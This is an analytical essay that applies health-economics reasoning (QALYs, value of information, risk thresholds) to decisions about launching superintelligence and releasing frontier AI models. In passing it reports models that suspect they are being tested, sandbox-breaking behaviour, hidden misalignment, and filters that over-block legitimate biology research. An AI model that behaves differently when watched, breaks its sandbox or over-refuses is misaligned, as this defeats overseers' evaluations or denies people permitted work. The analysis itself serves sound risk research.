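The calculation for a larger laboratory trial compared outbreaks with blocked research in dollars, using guessed prices. Drug committees mostly avoid guessing prices because they can count what they care about in QALYs. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure the effects of AI in nearly the same unit. Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, asks whether launching superintelligence would lengthen or shorten the lives of people now alive, and when the launch should happen.

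Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Bostrom gives no exact definition because his argument doesn't depend on one. He is replying to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people already die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise be fatal.

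The paper uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later. Bostrom leaves that analysis for future work.

### Where the 97% comes from

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average.

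If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 1,400, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ m₁) / (q₁ m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful one (1/1,400). The weights q₀ and q₁ give the quality of a year of life before and after, like the utility values that NICE gets from its questionnaire. At a constant risk m, a person lives 1/m years on average, or q/m QALYs. The condition therefore compares the QALYs from launching with those from not launching. If life after a launch were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

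Bostrom's model contains everything needed to calculate an EVPI, though he doesn't calculate one. If the risk that a launch is fatal is 5%, launching now gives each person an average of 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,330 years. Someone who knew beforehand whether the launch would be fatal would launch in 95% of cases and otherwise not launch, leaving people their remaining 40 years, for an average of 1,332. Perfect information is therefore worth two years per person. But people who died while waiting for it would lose the chance of a very long life, so a study that took more than about 23 days would not be worth the delay.

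### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model lets people delay the launch while researchers make it safer. The probability of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), it is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Expected remaining life for a launch at time t is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

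t* = (1/r) ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Otherwise it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is about 19%. Another year's work would then remove slightly less than two percentage points of risk, and the expected loss from deaths during that year would be about as large.

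The table gives some of Bostrom's results. In the last column, he discounts future years by 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further away it is.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
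| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 11.9 months |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, the risk soon falls so low that further delay would reduce it very little. When progress is slow, a year's delay makes the launch barely safer, and people still die in the meantime. Long waits are best when progress is at an intermediate rate.

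Discounting matters most when progress is slow, because it shrinks the gain from a successful launch. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the limit in the simplest model drops from 97% to 44%. At the 3.5% NICE normally uses for health, the limit would be about 40%. A drug committee that used Bostrom's inputs with its own discount rate would reject some launches that easily pass in his undiscounted model.

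Bostrom also considers a pause at the end of development, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system is finished, researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

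In another version, nobody knows how risky the system is, and periodic tests give clues. Bostrom compares the best policy that responds to the tests with the best fixed pause. The difference is effectively an EVSI, though he doesn't call it one. Across eight scenarios, testing raises expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%. He says the figures are small partly because he assumed infrequent and rather insensitive tests. In one scenario, testing leads to less caution, cutting the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raising the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge will act on the results, which was the difficulty with Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause.

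### A chance that everyone dies, or the certain death of most people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. Critics have seized on this reading. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

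Bostrom replied that the simplest model was meant to show only that developing AI raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that his later models include factors it ignores. He also said that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, even if the totals are the same, and that many people object to very unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

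The reply is right about the simplest model, but the later models still add up life-years and can lead to a launch at high risk. In the version with discounting, a doubled quality of life and some aversion to risk, a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year leads to a launch when the risk is still 20.6%.

QALY totals have the same weakness in medicine. Suppose a cheap drug killed 30% of its patients at once and gave the rest 1,400 years. For people with 40 years left, its net health effect would be positive even at NICE's discount rate. NICE never faces this choice because the medicines regulator must first license a drug as safe enough, and patients can refuse to take it. Bostrom's model has no such outside limits.

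### Future generations and consent

Bostrom's paper dismayed Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds the paper's focus on people alive today very unlike Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom say that the reckless conclusions follow from the person-affecting view and are not his own recommendations.

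Bostrom has said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, so its implications are worth working out. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper says its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But "swift to harbor, slow to berth" sounds like practical advice and is easier to remember than the caveat.

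The omission changes the answer a great deal. Suppose humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for F more years, and that those later lives count as much as present ones. That is worth F extra life-years for each person now living, whether or not superintelligence arrives, and extinction would destroy all of it. The limit on risk becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F):

| Future years of humanity counted | Highest acceptable risk |
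|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 1.3% |

Counting the next 10,000 years also makes research much more valuable. At a 5% risk, the perfect study would be worth a delay of almost 20 years, up from 23 days. Bostrom could object that superintelligence might help prevent human extinction from other causes, which would push the limits back up. Even so, whether to count people who don't exist yet matters more here than any test result could. NICE seldom has to decide this, because few of its decisions affect who will be born.

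Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom ignores what existing people want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. People care about their children, the survival of humanity and living in a world they understand, and their own life expectancy measures none of this.

Bostrom covers part of this. He argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents care about grandchildren, who would gain from delay, while the young care about older relatives, who would gain from haste. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, so some of his models give extra years diminishing value. At the setting he takes from health economics, someone with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between 80 years and dying at once,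 but accept it if it offered about 102 years instead of 80. Many people would surely refuse that too. The studies behind the setting concern lives of ordinary length, and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

Häggström's remedy is to require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't mention consent, although he compares developing superintelligence to surgery, and a surgeon needs the patient's permission. With superintelligence, a few companies or governments would make the decision for everyone. A poll would be a poor substitute for a patient's decision, because people who voted no would face the same risk as those who voted yes, but it would show whether the values in the model resemble anyone's.

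Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young, comfortable people. He argues that the best delay is shorter if the worst off are given extra weight.

### Guessed inputs and a missing comparison

Bostrom has said that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, and he advises readers not to dwell on exact numbers. Nobody has measured the starting risk or the rate at which safety work reduces it. With a starting risk of 50%, the best choice in the undiscounted model is to launch immediately if researchers remove 1% of the remaining risk each year, and to wait more than nine years if they remove 10%. A health economist would want to know the value of finding out which rate is correct, but the rate is a fixed input to the model.

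Most of the numbers in a medical appraisal come from sources such as trials or hospital records. Bostrom's main comparison is also open to question, because it assumes that people keep dying at today's rate until superintelligence is launched. He recognises that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, and in one set of results he lets the death rate fall sharply before launch, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Critics think he should have, since he treats the pace of safety work in far more detail. NICE would ask the same question of a drug company that compared its product with no treatment when a rival might soon be on sale.

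The model also gives a failed launch a value of zero, the same as death. Some critics worry more about a future in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. QALYs can represent this, because the EQ-5D allows scores below zero for states that people judge worse than death. If there is also a chance y that a launch leads to 1,400 years at a score of −1, the limit on x falls by two percentage points for each percentage point of y, but nobody has a sound basis for choosing y.

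### What the money would otherwise have bought

NICE's threshold makes sense because one budget pays for both a new drug and the care it displaces. Gains and losses are then in the same unit and fall on people who use the same health service.

Bostrom needs no threshold because his model contains no money. He compares the risk of death from launching with the deaths that result from waiting. This works for an imagined technology whose main benefit is a longer life, but less well for GPT-6 Astra, which mostly saves people time on coding and office work.

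Suppose that stricter filters on a model cost British firms £300 million a year in lost work. The loss comes out of the firms' earnings, and only a small part reaches the NHS through lower tax revenue, so hardly any patients go without care. Taking £300 million from the NHS budget would lose 12,000 QALYs at £25,000 each, but it would be wrong to subtract that number from the benefit of the filters.

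Developers do have limited computing power and skilled staff, and whatever they use for safety tests can't be used to train the next model. In principle, somebody could estimate what a month of that capacity would otherwise produce, but most of the harms and many of the benefits fall on people outside the company. A government testing body is a closer parallel to NICE. If the UK AI Security Institute has a fixed number of evaluators, weeks spent on one model are taken from another. The institute could estimate how much harm a typical week of testing prevents and use that as a threshold for choosing which studies to run. The threshold still wouldn't show whether a model's benefits justify its risks.

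Other effects of AI fit into life-years to different degrees:

- **Security** fits best. In the outbreak illustration, a doubling of beginners' success added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people who each lost 20 QALYs, the expected loss would be 2,000 QALYs a year.
- **Jobs** fit in part. If losing a job lowered a person's utility value by 0.05 for two years, 100,000 lost jobs would cost 10,000 QALYs. The figure would leave out lost income and status, except where they affected health, and also any gain to customers from cheaper services.
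- **Liberty** hardly registers. A healthy person whom the state watches all day could report no problems on any of the five EQ-5D questions and score 1.
- **The distribution of power** is harder still, because a sum over individuals doesn't record who controls whom. If a small group gained lasting control, the main harm might be that nobody could correct its later mistakes.

Bostrom knows that such effects matter. He lists ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing development into the military or creating a powerful enforcement apparatus. He includes none of them in his equations, which is one reason he says the paper doesn't support any particular policy.

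### Putting a price on lives

Economists who advise on road safety and pollution usually put a monetary value on lives by working out how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American regulators use values of about this size.

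Measuring effects in money would have helped with the laboratory trial. At $10 million a life, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion before any economic damage, the same as in the earlier calculation. Lost work is already measured in money, so the two sides can be compared without a health budget.

The method is reliable only for small risks to a few people at a time. Someone who will accept $1,000 to face a 1-in-10,000 risk won't accept $5 million to face a 50% risk, and many people would refuse any sum. At $10 million each, eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, which is several hundred years of the world's output. Nobody could pay that, so it can't be what people would give up to avoid extinction. Rich people will also pay more than poor people for the same protection. Regulators avoid this problem by using a single value for everybody, which is a moral choice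 rather than an observed value. No similar market exists for civil liberties or for a balance of power between governments.

### Trading growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones uses a broader unit, the wellbeing people get from being alive and from what they consume. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI technology that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

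A simple example shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people today value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the 10% gain exceeds 1% of the value of a year of life, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

People value their lives more as they get richer, so the planner always reaches this point. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner stops after 40 years, with a 33% chance that humanity has died out by then. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so a fall in mortality makes the planner accept much more risk.

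In this model, the ratio of growth to risk serves partly the same purpose as NICE's threshold, because it marks the point at which the risk of continuing becomes too high. But the acceptable risk rose from 4% to 33% when one assumption about the value of wealth changed, and economists disagree about that assumption. The example also assumes that everyone's consumption grows equally, so it can't represent a country in which output doubles and most workers gain nothing.

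### Separate limits for each harm

Developers have mostly avoided measuring AI's effects in a common unit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate capability thresholds for different fields, and the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for falling below a minimum standard of behaviour, regardless of its other merits. With separate limits, developers don't have to decide how many hacked companies are as bad as one outbreak. Limits are also easier for outsiders to check than estimates of net benefit, and harder for developers to adjust after seeing the results.

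Setting a separate limit for each field hides the trade-offs between fields but doesn't remove them. A model that falls just short of the limit in five fields can be more dangerous overall than one that slightly exceeds a single limit and is harmless in the other four, but only the second one is held back. The limits also imply a price for avoiding a death in each field. If a developer spends $50 million to avoid an expected death from cyberattacks and $1 million to avoid one from biological weapons, it could save more lives by moving some of the money from the first to the second, but it may never notice this without a common unit for comparing harms.

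Separate limits also complicate value-of-information analysis. A test matters if it could show that a model is on the other side of a limit from where the developer thought. The developer can estimate the chance of that but not how bad the mistake would be, so it can't tell whether an $11 million trial is worth running. Limits suit harms so serious that almost nobody would accept them for convenience. They are less suitable for filters that block some harmless research to prevent a small amount of misuse, because whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect.

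### What remains without the unit

Claxton and colleagues say that their principles don't presuppose any particular way of measuring health. A committee could replace the QALY with another measure of benefit and still ask the seven questions in the same order. It doesn't need a unit to ask whether a release commits costs that nobody can recover, whether researchers could do the study after release, or whether the uncertainty will resolve by itself. For the questions about net benefit and the value of research, it needs some way to compare gains with losses, even if that is only its considered judgement.

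OpenAI postponed releasing gpt-oss in July 2025 because it could not withdraw the weights once they were public. That decision did not require an estimate of the model's value in life-years.

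## Deciding under a small chance of catastrophe: the biological-weapons thresholds

Developers have also had to decide about biological-weapons risks without a common unit. Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly asked whether they can rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. A drug committee would ask how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and what patients would lose if it rejected the drug.

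### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections against people who want to steal a model's parameters or use the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below one. It had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but not yet for Opus 4. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold.

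OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks. In biology, a model reaches the High level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High.

The test results were mixed. On 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, the agent did no better than earlier models. On ten hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that beginners would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already close to the threshold, and several small gains could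 together take a model past it. It used almost the same words about GPT-5.

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) accepts that developers must prepare for severe harms before the evidence is clear, but in its account of misuse, a developer tests for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards only if it finds them. An inconclusive test, which led to safeguards under Anthropic's 2025 policy, would therefore not obviously do so under this approach.

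When safeguards sacrifice little of a model's benefit, Claxton's rule of acting on expected value usually gives the same answer as "cannot rule out". Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards reduce a model's benefit by 5% and prevent 90% of a loss 100 times as large as that benefit. They are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1 in 1,800. If the loss is 10,000 times the benefit, the threshold falls to about 1 in 180,000. Nobody can test a frontier model well enough to show that the chance is below thresholds like these.

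The two rules lead to different decisions when safeguards have large downsides. Claude Fable 5 blocked most biology research at first because Anthropic did not want to give the public what it gave vetted users of Mythos 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still refusing help with virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Each time, Anthropic had to weigh lost research against risk, and "cannot rule out" doesn't help with that because it doesn't specify how small a risk must be to ignore.

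### From known weapons to new ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June 2026 the company treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty".

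The evidence came largely from small exercises with experts. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In a trial more directly about weapons, five three-person teams used the model, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic concluded that the model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas, but that it was poor at generating new ideas and too optimistic about its plans.

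In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 either. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's most recent verdict, on Mythos 5.2 in November, was the same. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. In an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, graders estimated that the reports from teams using Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic has not published a number on either scale that would mean CB-2.

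The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe a model that helps moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now describes one that can stand in for world-leading specialists through the whole development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification and included it in the documentation for Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, 12 days before Mythos 5. Mythos 5 would probably have been harder to keep below the old threshold, given what Anthropic's experts found. The new wording is easier to test, but a threshold is a weak commitment if the developer can redefine it as its models approach it.

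In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from Opus 4.8. Automated tests have their own problem, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

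### What a test is worth when the loss is enormous

It is tempting to think that if a model might cause a catastrophe, research on it must be worth almost any price. An invented example shows why this is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing it gains 1 unit if it is safe and loses L units if it is dangerous. Withholding it gains and loses nothing. On average, releasing is worth

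0.99 − 0.01L

which is negative once L is above 99. A developer that knew the truth would release the model in the 99% of cases where it is safe, and gain 0.99. So if L is 100 or more, the developer would otherwise withhold the model and get nothing, and the EVPI is 0.99. It stays at 0.99 whether L is 100 or 100 trillion.

Now suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones. If the developer releases only after a pass, the average result is

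0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 0.10 × L = 0.9405 − 0.001L

| Loss if dangerous (L) | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Release | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | Withhold | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | Withhold | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10,000 | Withhold | 0.99 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the developer is close to indifferent between releasing and withholding the model. When the loss exceeds about 940, the test has no value because the developer would withhold the model whether it passed or failed. One dangerous model in ten passes, and at that loss even this small remaining risk outweighs the benefit of release.

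At L = 10,000, the test would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous models to be worth anything. To show this directly with the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need to run it on about 320 models known to be dangerous and miss none. A committee that followed Claxton wouldn't require 95% confidence, because its decision depends only on the expected miss rate. If it began by treating every miss rate as equally likely, about 105 dangerous models without a miss would be enough. For novel weapons, no developer has publicly identified even one such model. Researchers could train models to be dangerous and run the test on those, but a test that catches them might still miss models that weren't made dangerous on purpose.

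When the possible loss is huge, withholding is therefore the default. Research can then be worth no more than the benefit the developer gives up by withholding the model, and a test too weak to change that decision is worth nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI had a third choice, releasing with safeguards. Suppose filters reduce the benefit by 5% and prevent 99% of the harm. At L = 100, releasing with filters is worth 0.93 without any test. Finding out for certain whether the model is dangerous would add only 0.06, which helps explain why Anthropic put safeguards on Opus 4 first and kept testing afterwards. Research on whether the filters work is more useful. At L = 10,000, releasing with filters is slightly worse than withholding, so the filters too would have to stop more than 99% of the harm to make release worthwhile.

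Filters also have to be switched on to work. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic's biological filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to be planning an attack, so the lost protection may have been small. But no test of how well the filters block requests would have revealed that they were off.

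### When withholding is dangerous too

The limit on the value of research depends on one option being safe, and withholding the model might not be. A rival may release a dangerous model anyway, and defenders may then lack the vaccine or detection system that the withheld model would have helped them build.

Suppose that release and withholding each carry a separate 1% chance of disaster, with the same loss L. Releasing the model is still worth 0.99 − 0.01L, but withholding it now loses 0.01L on average, so releasing is better by 0.99 at any value of L. A developer that knew the truth would avoid both disasters, so the EVPI is 0.01L. At L = 10,000 that is 100 units, about a hundred times the previous limit. The imperfect test, which was worth nothing at this loss when withholding was safe, is now worth about 85.

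This is the best argument for spending heavily on research into catastrophic risks. It is a weaker argument for general release, at least in biology. Most people who would develop a vaccine work in institutions that an AI developer can check, and Anthropic already gives verified life scientists access to Mythos. Vetted access can supply much of the defence without general release. Unless withholding the model remains very dangerous even with vetted access, the decision resembles the original example, and the value of research is again limited.

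### When the expected loss has no limit

So far L has been a fixed number. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman considered what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst case is, using global warming as his example. Scientists must use the same limited data to estimate both how much the planet will warm and how wide the range of possible warming is. Doubt about the width of the range produces a fat tail, which means that extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a person's wellbeing falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and found that the expected loss was infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

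Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000, and so on forever. Each step adds 1 to the expected loss, so the expected loss is infinite. If the developer has a safe option, it should still take it. But if withholding also has a fat tail, both options have infinite expected losses, and the difference between them is undefined. EVPI is a difference of this kind, so it is undefined too.

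William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people are so averse to ruin that they put no limit on how bad it would be. A society with those preferences would give up almost everything to avoid a minute chance of extinction, and real societies don't behave like that. Even someone who thinks societies are wrong to neglect such risks would rarely spend everything on one of them.

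Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) objected to the assumption that the wellbeing gained from an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as people get poorer. If that gain has an upper limit, the expected loss is finite even with a fat tail. Depending on the limit, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify spending more on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

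Nordhaus and Pindyck seem right that the loss isn't infinite. An outbreak can't kill more people than are alive, although anyone who counts future generations will put the limit much higher. Weitzman also accepted that some limit was needed, but he worried that the answer would depend on where economists put it. For AI, how much the limit matters depends on whether there is a safe option. If withholding is safe, the limit hardly matters, because every loss above about 940 leads to the same decision in the example. If withholding is also dangerous, doubling the limit doubles the value of perfect information.

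### Whose probability?

The example also assumed that everyone agreed on the 1% chance of danger. The table keeps the loss at 100 and changes only that probability.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | EVPI | EVSI of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Withhold | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Withhold | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.001 | Release | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Three advisers whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe were each a factor of ten apart would recommend three different policies. The adviser with the highest estimate would withhold the model without testing it, the second would test it and release it if it passed, and the third would release it today unless the test were very cheap.

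Real estimates differ by as much. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts that accompanied the laboratory trial spanned a 200-fold range. Those are probabilities of an outbreak from any human cause, so they can't be used directly as the chance that one model is dangerous, but that chance depends on many of the same judgements. In an earlier forecasting tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%. The two groups had months to argue with each other and barely changed their estimates.

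Drug appraisers also have to rely on expert opinion, for example about how long a drug's effect lasts after a trial ends. They usually combine several experts' estimates into one distribution. In the AI example, the value of the test depends on how the estimates are combined. The ordinary average of the three probabilities is 0.037, which makes the test worth 0.54. Their geometric mean, which treats tenfold disagreements upwards and downwards equally, is 0.01, which makes it worth 0.84. Both favour running the test. The two results differ much less than the advisers do, so an average is a reasonable way to reach a decision, although it doesn't show which adviser is right.

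If a developer publishes only the word "low", outsiders cannot do even this. In the table, 0.01 and 0.001 are both low, but they lead to opposite decisions. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on judging overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the system card for Mythos Preview. That is closer to how a drug committee decides, but the committee would also have a numerical estimate to discuss.

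### An agreed maximum risk

One way to avoid estimating every gain and loss is to agree on how much risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents that manufacturers have to meet. AI developers set their own thresholds, mostly for capability rather than risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that some developers treat these thresholds as reasons not to release a model, while others treat them as triggers for extra safeguards. Developers also often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice calls for, which should allow for tests that underestimate a model and safeguards that fail.

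Suppose a regulator allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per release. In the example, a model that passed the test would still have about a 1-in-940 chance of being dangerous, so the developer could not release it. A limit of 1 in 10,000 gives the same answer as valuing the loss at about 10,000 times the benefit. The regulator is still choosing a value for the loss, but it does so once, in public and for every developer, which is better than each company choosing its own in private. The drawback is that a trivial upgrade and a model that might cure a disease face the same limit.

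A hundred releases, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, would also carry a total risk of about 1%, so a limit would have to cover a period or a whole industry. Someone would then have to show that a model meets the limit. Aviation regulators have long records of part failures and crashes, but AI developers have no record of biological catastrophes to learn from, so their risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

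### Planning for the worst case

A stricter approach ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, this means withholding the model even if the chance of danger is one in a trillion. It also means that no test has any value unless it is perfect. Applied consistently, the rule would stop almost all technology. It also provides no basis for choosing when withholding could be as disastrous as releasing.

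Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder version in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The decision-maker keeps a set of credible probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. With the three advisers' probabilities and a loss of 100, releasing after a pass is worth −0.145 at the pessimist's probability of 0.1, so the developer withholds.

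This rule suits decisions that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's parameters. But the most pessimistic adviser always decides, so people would argue over who counts as credible. A developer choosing its own advisers could leave the pessimist out.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that it can, and uses the results of attempts to break the safeguards to argue that attackers won't get the model to do it.

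Anthropic's two thresholds fit this distinction closely. For known weapons, it no longer argues inability and relies on its safeguards. For new weapons, it still argues mainly from inability, citing the weaknesses its experts found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the form more explicitly for a different danger, that a model might act against its developer's wishes. It gives a chain of numbered claims, including one that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Readers can see which claims are weakest and ask which study might overturn one of them, which is a rough substitute for calculating EVSI when nobody can estimate the loss.

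A safety case doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. The developer still has to decide that, and "somewhat likely" can't be compared with a limit of 1 in 10,000. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can measure how hard it is to get past safeguards but can't yet translate that into overall risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and that a tidy argument about the known dangers of a fast-changing one may create false confidence because it can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of. An outside reviewer paid to find flaws in the safety case would help with this more than a longer document would.

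If models keep improving, the inability argument will probably fail for new weapons at some point. Anthropic would then need a red-teamed case that holds against the attackers most able to use such help, including governments. In June 2026 it judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5 without its safeguards, for instance by stealing the parameters, though it did not think states were prioritizing such attempts. Filters that resist jailbreaks offer no protection against someone who has stolen the model and can run it without them.

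## Regulating now or gathering evidence first: California from SB 1047 to SB 53

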